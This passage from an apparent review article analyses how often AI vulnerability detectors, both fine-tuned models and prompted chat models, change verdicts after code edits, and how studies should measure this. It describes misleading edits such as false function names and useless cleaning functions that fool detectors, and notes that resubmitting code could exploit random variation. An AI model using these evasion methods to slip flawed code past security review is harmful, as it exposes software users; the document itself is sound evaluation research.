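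If seven edits each flip 10% of verdicts independently, at least one edit will flip the verdict on about 52% of functions. Real edits are rarely independent. The share would be 10% if all seven flipped the same functions and 70% if no two flipped the same function, so a reader cannot work out the flip rate of a typical edit from this share alone.

Chance alone can make a verdict flip under at least one of several edits. If a model flags every function with probability 0.9 on each run, and seven edits have no effect, the probability that at least one of the seven edited verdicts differs from the original is 57%. A fair control is to rerun the model on the original code seven times and count the functions on which any rerun differs from the first verdict. An attacker could exploit this variation by submitting the same code repeatedly.

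### Measured rerun disagreement

Ullah and colleagues tested repeatability in 2023, before measuring the effect of edits. They used two vulnerable programs, one with an out-of-bounds write in C and one with SQL injection in Python, and the patched version of each. They tested the models on each program ten times with each of six prompts, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.0. At 0.2, every model gave inconsistent verdicts on at least one test. At 0.0, three of the five best-performing models became fully consistent, but GPT-4 and Google's chat-bison did not.

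GPT-4's results on the vulnerable C program at temperature 0.0 varied between prompts and between runs of the same prompt. It was right in eight runs out of ten with one prompt, two with another, four with each of two others, and none with the remaining two. On the patched version it made one mistake in 60 runs. If every wrong answer was the opposite verdict, two runs with the same prompt on the same version of the program would disagree about 16% of the time on average. At temperature 0.2 the figure is 14%, so the lower temperature did not make GPT-4 more consistent here. This variation is a reason for caution about Ullah and colleagues' finding that edits could lead GPT-4 to a wrong answer in 17% of cases.

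Several things can still make a model's output vary at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the arithmetic, changes to the provider's computers and unannounced updates to the model. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too.

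GPT-4 is now an old model, and more recent measurements mostly concern agents or scans that produce lists of findings. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. They ran five prompts three times each on every plugin and checked whether the agent's report contained the known flaw. The middle column below gives the share of the 20 plugin-prompt combinations that had the same outcome in all three runs. The last column converts this to rerun disagreement, counting two of the three pairs of runs as disagreeing when the runs split two to one.

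| Model | Same outcome in all three runs | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 95% | 3% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 85% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 17% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 50% | 33% |

Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in 35% of combinations in each of the three runs, although half of its outcomes changed between runs. The consistency figures are also high partly because no model ever found the flaw in one of the plugins, so a quarter of each model's combinations were consistent failures. With only 20 combinations per model, small differences between models mean little.

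Repeatability also depends on what the model reports. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code analyser, ran each scan five times. Of the findings that matched the company's own tool, 84.8% appeared in all five scans. Of the other findings, only 13.7% appeared in all five, and half appeared just once. Any two scans would differ on one of these other findings about 40% of the time. The percentages cover only findings that appeared at least once, so they exclude flaws that every scan missed.

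*The History Is the Detector* (2026) found a similar split in ten identical runs on Pillow, a Python image library. The search step produced the same 30,594 candidate matches each time, and an agent then judged them. Of the findings based on several of the agent's judgements, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those based on one. A flip in a finding based on one judgement is therefore weak evidence that an edit had any effect.

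Cichoń and Dmitruk provide indirect evidence of how often chat models that judge single functions change their answers on a rerun. They had each model judge each function three times at temperature 0.7 and took the majority verdict. They also estimated how much a model's score would vary with only one run. On 1,000 vulnerable-patched pairs, the share that a model got right had a standard deviation between 0.004 and 0.011. If the pairs vary independently, the expected share of pairs whose result changes on a second run is twice the variance multiplied by the number of pairs. By this calculation, a second run would change whether the model got a pair right for roughly 3% to 24% of pairs, depending on the model. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since three runs don't capture all the variation. These figures are for pairs, and the rerun disagreement for single verdicts could be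 different.

Models that grade other models' answers show a similar range. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which these models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Because the rate of disagreement between reruns varies so much with the model, task and temperature, an evaluator cannot use a rate from another study.

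### What a report of flips must state

The report should give the number of runs on each version of the code, along with the model version, prompt and temperature. Zheng and colleagues note in their survey of metamorphic testing that existing studies often run each test only once or a few times, and they recommend repeated runs and significance tests. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) did this for models that write code. It generated ten outputs for each original and each altered prompt, and used Fisher's exact test to check whether the pass rates differed by more than chance would explain. Ten runs can detect only large effects. If all ten runs on the original return "vulnerable", the difference reaches the usual 5% threshold only when five or fewer of the ten runs on the edited version do the same. Across hundreds of functions, some differences will reach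 that threshold by chance.

The evaluator should run the unedited control as many times as the edited code and mix the two kinds of run. If all the runs on the original code come first, an unannounced update to the model could look like an effect of the edit. The evaluator must also turn off caching, because some services store an answer and return it when the same request arrives again. Reruns would then appear to agree every time, and the evaluator would attribute every random flip to the edit.

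A report should break flips down by direction and by the true label where it is known, and list missing verdicts separately. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of runs when each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), but missing verdicts disappeared when the limit was 32,768. If an edit makes answers longer, more of them could exceed the limit, and an evaluator who counted missing verdicts as "safe" would record false flips.

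The margin of error must account for the relationship between versions of the same function. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) applied seven edits, which made its test set seven times larger, but seven versions of one function contain much less information than seven different functions. Suppose an evaluator applies seven edits to 200 functions and finds a flip rate of 25%. Treating the 1,400 pairs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points. If the seven versions of each function always flipped together, the correct margin would be 6 points. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this relationship even if the evaluator doesn't know how strong it is. It draws 200 functions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all versions of each function together, including reruns and any patched version. It then recalculates the flip rate and repeats the process perhaps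 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting flip rates form the 95% confidence interval.

Finally, the evaluator should count the functions each edit could be applied to. *Trusting the Tool* had 374 functions in its main sample, but could construct false reassurances for only 83 of them. Similarly, renaming might work on all 200 functions in a test set, while converting a `for` loop works on only 20. Three flips among those 20 is a flip rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. To compare the two edits, the evaluator should use only the 20 functions on which both work, because functions with loops may be harder to judge even before they are edited.

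## Flip rates in fine-tuned detectors

Most studies of fine-tuned detectors report how an edit changes accuracy or F1, not how many verdicts flip. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen found a flip rate of 49% for two detectors, but Risse and Böhme and most researchers since have published score changes. A score change only sets a minimum for the flip rate. If accuracy falls by four percentage points, for example, at least 4% of the verdicts flipped.

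### Retraining on edited code

The founding work on this question is Risse and Böhme's study, published in 2023 and again at USENIX Security in 2024. Several teams had already shown that behaviour-preserving edits lower the scores of models trained on code, and that training on edited code recovers much of the loss. But those teams had tested the retrained models on the edit used in training or a similar one, such as a second way of renaming variables. Risse and Böhme asked whether the recovery would extend to a different kind of edit.

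They used six detectors built on small language models: UniXcoder, CoTexT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBART. The largest, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters. Their first algorithm works like this:

1. Train a detector on unedited code and score it on an unedited test set.
2. Apply one edit to every function in the test set and score the same detector again.
3. Apply that edit to every function in the training set too, train a new detector, and score it on the edited test set.
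4. Score the new detector on test sets changed by each of the other edits.
5. Repeat for every edit and average the results.

With 11 edits, there are 110 combinations in which the training edit differs from the test edit. Training a detector on code full of irrelevant comments should also help it handle, for example, an unnecessary function if it learned to ignore irrelevant text in general, but not if it learned only to handle comments.

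The table shows the results on Devign. Each loss is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original score in the second column.

| Detector | Original accuracy | Loss on edited code | Loss after training on the same edit | Loss after training on a different edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
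| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 3.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| PLBART | 63.3% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The loss averaged 2.5 points overall, 0.7 when the training and test edits matched, and 3.2 when they differed. On VulDeePecker, where Risse and Böhme used F1, the corresponding losses were 4.3, 0.8 and 5.9 points.

These are all score changes, which only loosely constrain the flip rate. If a detector's accuracy falls from 69.3% to 65.0%, as UniXcoder's did on average, its flip rate could be anything from 4.3% to about 66%.

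Risse and Böhme also report the results in relative terms. Matching edits restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, while different edits increased the losses by 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively. The 77.5% figure is high because it averages each detector's relative change, and CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, though only from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The average loss across the six detectors grew by about 37%.

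There is fairly strong evidence that training on one edit gives no protection against another, since the losses grew for all six detectors on Devign and for four of the six on VulDeePecker. It is less clear that such training does harm, because scores can vary slightly between training runs on identical data, and a difference of 0.7 points could partly be chance. Retraining several times on unedited code would show how much the scores vary.

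In another experiment, Risse and Böhme applied one random edit to each training function, choosing from every edit except the one used for testing. This recovered part of the lost performance. They expected this because their catalogue contains groups of similar edits. If the test edit adds a comment, the detector has probably trained on functions with other kinds of added comment. Leaving out a whole family of edits would be a harder test of whether variety helps.

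Risse and Böhme tested each detector after each of ten passes through the training data and used its highest accuracy. The highest scores on the original and edited code may come from different passes, so the version that did best on the original code lost at least as much accuracy as the table shows.

Other metrics seem to come from different evaluation passes too. CodeBERT's published recall on Devign is 57.2%, and its false-alarm rate is 2.6%. With about 46% of the functions vulnerable, these rates imply an accuracy of 79%, but the reported accuracy is 65.1%. It would therefore be unwise to infer the direction of the flips from the recall and false-alarm figures.

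### Which edits cost the most accuracy

The averages combine edits with very different effects. On Devign, adding white space lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, and removing comments or renaming lowered it by about one point or less. Three edits lowered it much more, by amounts that depended on the detector: changing the order of the parameters (2.3 to 10.6 points), pasting code from the training set into a comment (2.1 to 11.5), and adding a call to an extra function (1.8 to 18.1). The largest drop means that a single edit flipped at least 18% of one detector's verdicts.

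The detectors also had different weaknesses. Moving the code into a separate function hurt CodeBERT far more than the other detectors, and adding a simple comment especially hurt UniXcoder.

Risse and Böhme take a loss of less than one point to mean that less than 1% of predictions went from right to wrong. That follows only if no predictions went from wrong to right, so the small losses from renaming do not show that the detectors ignored names.

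Limits on input length may explain some of the larger losses. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder accept at most 512 tokens, according to *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, which warns that truncating longer functions can cause labelling errors. A function may keep its "vulnerable" label after losing the lines that contain the flaw. During testing, an inserted comment or function could push the flaw past the limit, and the detector might then answer "safe" because it never received the flawed lines. An evaluator can rule this out by using only functions that fit within the limit both before and after the edit.

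Inserting dead code has raised detectors' scores on Devign but lowered them on Big-Vul, another collection of real C and C++ functions. This may be because dead code makes detectors answer "vulnerable" more often. Many of the extra flags would be correct on Devign, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable, but most would be false alarms on Big-Vul, where most functions are safe. The scores alone are not enough to test this explanation, but counting flips in each direction would test it.

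Wrong labels also distort score changes. Risse and Böhme checked 100 Devign functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not. They could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. When a label is wrong, a flip that introduces a mistake counts as a correction, and a flip that corrects a mistake counts as a new one. If a quarter of all labels were wrong at random, a true fall of four points in accuracy would be measured as a fall of two, but the flip rate would not change.

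### Telling a flaw from its patch

Risse and Böhme's second algorithm tests whether a detector changes its verdict when it should. They took the vulnerable functions in Devign, which come from FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, and extracted the patched version of each from the projects' histories. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable. For each of six types of detector, they trained one model on Devign and another on VulnPatchPairs, and tested both on each dataset. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the six types.

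| Training data | Tested on Devign | Tested on vulnerable-patched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable-patched pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

The detectors trained on Devign lost an average of 2.5 points when edits preserved the code's behaviour, but over 22 points when the safe functions were patched versions of the vulnerable ones. Their small losses on edited code are therefore poor evidence that they based their verdicts on the flaw.

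However, the 43.4% is odd because it is below 50%. A detector that could not distinguish a function from its patched version would give both the same verdict and score exactly 50%. A detector scores lower only if it gets both versions wrong more often than it gets both right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it labelled at least 41% of the pairs backwards, calling the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable.

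Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors cannot distinguish vulnerable functions from their patches. CodeBERT did respond to some difference between the two, but in the wrong direction. One possible cause is that the vulnerable functions came from Devign and the patched ones directly from the projects, so the two sets might differ systematically in formatting. The results for three other detectors, VulBERTa, PLBART and CoTexT, fit the conclusion better, with scores between 50.3% and 52.7%.

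Training on the pairs raised the average to 59.8%, so the detectors could learn something about patches. But these detectors scored only 55.9% on Devign, ten points lower than detectors trained on Devign.

### Newer and larger detectors

The six detectors date from 2020 to 2022 and are tiny by current standards, so their scores are out of date. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* covers 18 models and fine-tunes 14 of them, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Most models' scores fell by varying amounts after behaviour-preserving edits. Scores also fell when different rules were used to standardise the training and test code. Most models still performed reasonably well after abstraction, which replaces specific names with generic ones, so they were not relying only on the words in the code.

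The same study includes a detector that would look stable only because it rarely flags anything. UniXcoder, trained on 5,431 vulnerable functions and 179,489 safe ones, found only 7.8% of the vulnerable functions in the main test set. By calculation, it flagged about 1% of that set. Even an edit that removed every flag would produce a flip rate of only about 1%.

When trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, UniXcoder found 77.7% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 30% of the test set. This detector is more useful than the one that misses nearly all vulnerable functions, but it would look worse in a comparison of flip rates because it has many more flags that an edit could reverse.

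*The Semantic Trap* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. Its two datasets share the same 24,758 vulnerable functions but have different safe ones, 19,418 in each. The safe functions are fixed versions of vulnerable functions in the patched set, and functions that have nothing to do with the flaws in the unrelated set.

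Detectors trained on the unrelated set did well on new examples from it, with Llama-3.1-8B reaching 81.2% accuracy. On the patched set its accuracy was only 57.9%, because it flagged 97.0% of the vulnerable functions and 94.4% of the patched ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the detectors had learned which kinds of code tend to be vulnerable, such as code that copies memory, without learning to recognise the flaws. In one case from PostgreSQL, a loop copies data into a buffer but never reduces its count of the remaining space. The patch fixes this by adding one line, `len -= res;`. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B classified both versions as vulnerable.

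Overlap between training and test data may be a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. Llama found 97.0% of the vulnerable functions in the patched set but 85.0% in the unrelated set, although both sets drew on the same pool. Huang and colleagues used 90% of each dataset for training and 10% for testing. If they split the two datasets separately, about nine in ten of the vulnerable functions in the patched test set would also have been in the unrelated training set. A detector could recognise those functions from training and flag the patched versions because they look almost identical.

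Even without that overlap, the detectors struggled with patches. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained detectors on the patched set and kept both versions of each function together, either in training or in testing. Detectors trained to output only a label were right 51% to 54% of the time on the most similar pairs and 58% to 64% of the time on the least similar pairs in the comparison. They may be responding to the amount of altered text, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small patches are also harder for anyone to judge.

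Huang and colleagues tested robustness by applying seven neutral edits, modelled on Ullah and colleagues' trivial edits, to the test functions. The label-only detectors' F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. Because the study pooled all seven edits, its results do not show whether, for example, renaming lowered F1 more than changing white space did.

An earlier version of the study gives more detail about individual weaknesses. The table covers out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) in the patched set for detectors trained on the unrelated set. Each cell gives the values before and after the edits.

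| Detector | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.4% → 83.9% | 90.6% → 79.0% | 52.4% → 52.1% | 66.7% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% → 76.1% | 96.5% → 72.9% | 50.2% → 51.3% | 66.0% → 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% → 77.7% | 89.5% → 69.9% | 54.1% → 53.7% | 68.0% → 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 94.4% → 74.0% | 91.0% → 70.3% | 51.4% → 51.6% | 65.8% → 60.2% |
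| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 92.3% → 70.0% | 86.4% → 66.7% | 52.4% → 51.5% | 65.7% → 58.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but many verdicts flipped. Averaged over the seven edits, the share of functions Llama flagged fell by about 21 percentage points for vulnerable functions and 20 for patched ones, so at least 20% of its verdicts changed from "vulnerable" to "safe". The same calculation gives a minimum flip rate of about 12% for Qwen3-8B and between 20% and 23% for the other three models. The models ran at temperature 0, so random variation probably accounts for little of the change.

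Before the edits, the detectors flagged nearly every function, so their accuracy could barely fall. The edits removed flags from both vulnerable and patched functions, and the corrections on patched functions nearly offset the new mistakes on vulnerable ones. The fall in F1 mostly reflects the smaller number of flags. If the detectors had memorised many of the vulnerable functions, that might also explain why they flagged so many at first, and fewer once the edits made the functions look less like the copies in the training data.

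The later version of the study also includes detectors trained to write out their reasoning before giving a label. Their F1 scores mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points after the edits, and sometimes rose. Huang and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning makes detectors more robust. However, the reasoning version of Llama had a lower F1 on the unrelated set without edits (70.7%, compared with 83.7% for the version without reasoning), largely because it missed more vulnerable functions.

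The stable F1 scores do not prove that these detectors flip less. A detector that flags almost every function can flip almost only towards "safe", so its flips noticeably lower F1. The reasoning version of Llama flagged 69% of the vulnerable functions and 65% of the patched ones, so many of its verdicts could flip in each direction and their effects on F1 could cancel out. Comparing its verdicts on each function before and after the edits would show how often it flips.

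## Flip rates in prompted chat models

A chat model has not been fine-tuned on one dataset's labels, so it has had less opportunity than a fine-tuned detector to learn that dataset's quirks. It can still rely on a misleading function name, and its answers also depend on how the user words the question. Most published tests of chat models also report changes in score rather than flip rates.

### SecLLMHolmes, 2023

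The first broad test was SecLLMHolmes. Ullah and colleagues tested eight models as they stood in October 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 models chat-bison and codechat-bison, three sizes of Meta's Code Llama, and StarChat. All are now long out of date. The 228 test programs consisted of 48 written by hand, 30 taken from real projects, and 150 edited versions of the handwritten ones, 84 with neutral edits and 66 with mostly misleading ones.

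Ullah and colleagues asked the models whether a program contained one named type of weakness. They tested each model on the edited programs with a plain question and with its two best prompts from earlier experiments, one with worked examples and one without. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong after the edit, but not those that changed from wrong to right, so their figures are minimum flip rates.

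The abstract reports wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. These rates are higher than the error rates with any single prompt, as GPT-4's results show.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Correct answers lost after neutral edits (84 programs) | Correct answers lost after misleading edits (66 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0 | 5 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 12 | 3 |
| Step-by-step instructions with worked examples | 0 | 10 |

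With a single prompt, GPT-4 went from a right answer to a wrong one on between 3% and 10% of the 150 edited programs. Ullah and colleagues do not explain how they got 17%, but GPT-4's two best prompts, both step-by-step, together produced 25 such changes, all on different programs, which is 16.7% of 150. The 17% is therefore probably the share of edited programs on which GPT-4 went from right to wrong with at least one of those two prompts. The same calculation for chat-bison gives between 23% and 31%, depending on how many programs its two prompts both failed on, which is consistent with the published 26%.

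The next table totals the losses across all eight models and their prompts. For two of the Code Llama models, the plain question was also the best prompt without examples, so those results count only once.

| Edit | Kind | Correct answers lost | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename parameters at random | Neutral | 9 of 264 | 3.4% |
| Rename the function at random | Neutral | 14 of 264 | 5.3% |
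| Add unreachable code | Neutral | 21 of 264 | 8.0% |
| Add random code in comments | Neutral | 19 of 264 | 7.2% |
| Insert white space | Neutral | 11 of 264 | 4.2% |
| Add a useless function | Neutral | 13 of 264 | 4.9% |
| Add a newline character | Neutral | 15 of 264 | 5.7% |
| Rename variables to "buffer" | Misleading | 10 of 264 | 3.8% |
| Name a safe function "vulnerable_func" | Misleading | 52 of 264 | 19.7% |
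| Name an unsafe function "non_vulnerable_func" | Misleading | 98 of 264 | 37.1% |
| Use `strcpy` or `strcat` safely | Misleading | 18 of 264 | 6.8% |
| Add a cleaning function that does not remove the flaw | Misleading | 24 of 198 | 12.1% |
| Hide an unsafe function behind a safe name | Misleading | 18 of 198 | 9.1% |

Overall, the models lost 5.5% of their answers after neutral edits and 15.2% after misleading ones. The two false function names caused 150 of the 220 losses from misleading edits.

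The differences between the neutral edits are too small to rank. StarChat with a single prompt accounts for 7 of the 21 losses from unreachable code and 6 of the 15 from newlines. All seven neutral edits also use the same 12 programs, so one chance correct answer on an original program could produce up to seven apparent losses. GPT-4's 12 losses with step-by-step instructions could have come from as few as three programs. This is a serious possibility because GPT-4 gave different verdicts on identical code in the repeat test. GPT-4 also extracted the verdict from each model's response and could record that there was none, so some of the losses may be missing verdicts.

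Some neutral edits seemed to reverse a model's verdict. In one C program, a buffer has room for four characters per input character, but the program replaces every ampersand with five. Chat-bison classified the program as vulnerable, then as safe after Ullah and colleagues added white space. Without reruns of the original program, it is hard to know whether the white space caused the change.

Misleading names have a much clearer effect. When asked the plain question, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama lost none of its correct answers after 84 neutral edits, but it lost 9 out of 12 when the function was named "non_vulnerable_func". It had looked stable under neutral edits partly because it tended to answer "vulnerable" whatever the code. In the repeat test, it gave that answer every time for both vulnerable programs and both patched ones.

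The tendency to answer "vulnerable" also makes the effects of the two false names hard to compare. The name "non_vulnerable_func" appeared only in vulnerable programs, where a model with this tendency starts with many correct answers that the name could make wrong. Most of the models often misjudged the patched programs even without a false name, and "vulnerable_func" appeared only in those. The gap between 37.1% and 19.7% therefore does not show that a false hint of safety is more persuasive than a false hint of danger.

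GPT-4's results also suggest that no single prompt worked best against every kind of edit. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed its losses from neutral edits, but it then failed on five of the nine programs that had a useless cleaning function. With step-by-step instructions alone, the pattern was reversed. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to test a prompt on both kinds of edit before relying on it.

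### Misleading edits and newer models

In December 2025, Wu, Li and colleagues repeated the six misleading edits on newer models in *SoK*, a review of security in AI tools for code. They tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B, along with a fine-tuned UniXcoder. The base set, taken from Big-Vul, had 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in each of C and C++. They prompted the chat models to work through four steps and look for any vulnerability, whereas in SecLLMHolmes the models were told which weakness to look for.

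Each edit applied to only some of the functions. For example, the useless cleaning functions went into 22 vulnerable functions in C and six in C++. Wu and colleagues measured the relative change in accuracy for each edit and averaged these changes.

| Model | Mean relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3 | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
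| Llama 4 | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

GPT-4o ranks first, but it may have flipped as often as the other models, with more of its flips being corrections. The average keeps the sign of each change, so a gain under one edit cancels a loss under another. Across the four edits that Wu and colleagues used to compare the languages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.3% in C and rose by 6.7% in C++. They attribute this mostly to its low starting accuracy on the functions used for the "non-vulnerable" renaming. A model that starts with few correct answers has few to lose, and a few corrections produce a large relative gain.

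The individual edits are more informative than the ranking. False function names and useless cleaning functions lowered accuracy across the models, while suggestive variable names and disguised unsafe functions generally had little effect. SecLLMHolmes had a similar pattern, with false function names and useless cleaning functions at the top and variables called "buffer" near the bottom. The two studies used different code and models released roughly two years apart, so this weakness does not seem to be peculiar to the models of 2023. (The review's table of sample sizes lists vulnerable functions for the renaming meant for safe ones, and the reverse. This is probably a labelling slip, since a true hint would not have misled the models.)

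Adding safe uses of `strcpy` and `strcat` shifted models in opposite directions, which an average over all the models would hide. Qwen3, Claude and Gemini became more likely to answer "vulnerable", as intended, but the other models became more likely to answer "safe". The inserted code included proper length checks, and some models may have treated these as a sign of careful programming.

UniXcoder scored highest on unedited code, with an F1 of about 85%, compared with 61% to 66% for the chat models. Wu and colleagues conclude that specialised models can outperform general ones on this task. But they fine-tuned UniXcoder on Big-Vul's training functions and tested it on functions from the same dataset, while the chat models received no examples. Some of UniXcoder's advantage must come from this familiarity, but it is unclear how much, because the experiment included no second dataset. Risse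 and Böhme's detectors lost about ten points of accuracy when their training data came from a different collection than their test data.

The chat models' F1 scores are also close to the 67% that a model would get by flagging every function in a test set that is half vulnerable. The chat models may have done better than this suggests, since F1 doesn't count correct "safe" verdicts, but they probably didn't separate vulnerable from safe functions very well even before the edits.

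Wu and colleagues also report that robustness had little to do with accuracy on unedited code. Gemini, for example, had the highest F1 of the six chat models and the largest loss. Measuring the two separately is sensible, but the evidence that they are unrelated is weak. With only seven models, six of which have F1 scores within about five points of each other, even a strong relationship would be hard to detect.

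All six edits contain false hints, so the 4.4% and 19.1% figures can't be used to estimate how often these models' verdicts would flip after routine code maintenance.

### Renaming in Java programs

The best recent evidence on neutral edits comes from *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (November 2025). To choose a model for a programming tool that explains security warnings, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of more than 2,000 small Java test programs covering 11 types of vulnerability. They then renamed the variables, methods and classes and tested the models again. The table gives the ten best models' scores before and after renaming.

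| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% → 75% | 98% → 96% | 87% → 84% |
| o3-mini | 82% → 84% | 90% → 88% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% → 75% | 96% → 95% | 83% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | 59% → 53% | 100% → 99% | 74% → 69% |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 70% → 65% | 75% → 68% | 72% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 57% → 56% | 96% → 96% | 72% → 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% → 55% | 98% → 97% | 70% → 70% |
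| Gemma 2 (9B) | 53% → 53% | 99% → 88% | 69% → 66% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 57% → 52% | 86% → 88% | 69% → 65% |
| CodeLlama (70B) | 53% → 52% | 96% → 94% | 68% → 67% |

F1 fell for seven models, stayed the same for o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and rose by one point for GPT-5-mini. The largest fall was six points. Johnson and colleagues report no reruns of the original programs, so changes of a point or so could be random.

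It is possible to estimate the flips behind a steady F1, because precision and recall together give the number of false alarms for each vulnerable program in the test set:

false alarms per vulnerable program = recall × (1/precision − 1)

For every 100 vulnerable programs, o3-mini raised about 17 false alarms after renaming, down from about 20, and missed two more vulnerabilities. At least five verdicts must therefore have flipped per 100 vulnerable programs, although F1 stayed at 86%. The true number could be much higher, since opposite flips cancel out.

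GPT-4o's F1 fell by only five points, but its false alarms rose from about 69 to 88 for every 100 vulnerable programs. Roughly half of the benchmark's programs are vulnerable, so at least 10% of GPT-4o's verdicts flipped, nearly all from a correct "safe" to "vulnerable". The original names had apparently helped it recognise safe code.

A model that flagged every program as vulnerable would have an F1 of about 67%, and seven of the ten models scored between 65% and 70% after renaming. GPT-4o-mini's F1 stayed at 70%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it flagged almost every program both before and after renaming. o3-mini's steady score is stronger evidence because it correctly judged most of the safe programs to be safe both times.

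GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which all reason before they answer, were the only models in the table that stayed well above the score for flagging everything. It is unclear whether reasoning protects models from edits, because *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that reasoning models did better on plain code but were more sensitive to obfuscation, which makes code deliberately hard to read. The results may differ because the obfuscation study includes much heavier rewriting, such as assembly code and virtualisation, which turns part of a program into instructions for a custom interpreter. Reasoning might help a model handle an unhelpful variable name but not a program rewritten this heavily.

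The OWASP Benchmark and its answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Renaming would make the programs harder to recognise, so part of a model's drop in performance could come from failing to recall memorised answers. The programs are also artificial and written to a common pattern. In a real project, the same models might depend more on names, because names there describe what the code is for, or less, if the surrounding code gives them other clues.

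### Comparing the studies

A short search of preprints found no function-level test of fixed or random edits on models released in 2026, although one may exist. *Beyond True or False* (2026) includes older models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and mainly examines the explanations behind their verdicts. The October 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues is about agents. The results in the table may therefore overstate or understate how often current chat models flip.

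| Study | Models | Code | Edits | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | Eight from 2023 | 12 short C and Python programs | Seven neutral | Answers going from right to wrong | 5.5% |
| Ullah and colleagues | Eight from 2023 | Short C and Python programs | Six mostly misleading | Answers going from right to wrong | 15.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Six chat models from 2024 and 2025 | Real C and C++ functions | Six mostly misleading | Mean relative change in accuracy | −4.4% to −19.1% |
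| Johnson and colleagues | Best ten of 22 | Artificial Java programs | Renaming | Change in F1 | −6 points to +1 point |

The rows cannot be ranked, because their results measure different things. The 15.2% for the 2023 models counts only losses, the averages for the newer models subtract gains from losses, and the change in F1 is a third measure. The gap between 15.2% and GPT-4o's 4.4% doesn't show that chat models have become three times as robust, because the two numbers would differ even if the same model had produced both.

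The tasks also differ, and looking for one named weakness in a short program is probably easier than looking for any vulnerability in a real function. The 2023 study applied its misleading edits to a different selection of programs from its neutral ones, so the gap between 5.5% and 15.2% is not purely an effect of the false hints. None of these averages puts an upper limit on the damage someone could do by searching for edits that fool a particular model.

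## Whether the explanation survives the edit

A developer needs to know whether code is vulnerable and what to fix. A chat model's explanation should make clear what to fix, but an edit can change the explanation even when the verdict stays the same. Suppose a model calls the original `show_name` function vulnerable because a 16-character name puts the zero byte at `buf[16]`. Someone then renames `buf` to `tmp` and `len` to `n`. The table shows the four possible combinations of verdict and explanation.

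| | Same cause | Different cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | "Vulnerable: a 16-character name puts the zero byte at `tmp[16]`." | "Vulnerable: `memcpy` can copy more than 16 bytes into `tmp`." |
| Flipped verdict | "Safe: the zero byte can go one place past the end, but this is harmless." | "Safe: the check on `n` keeps every write inside `tmp`." |

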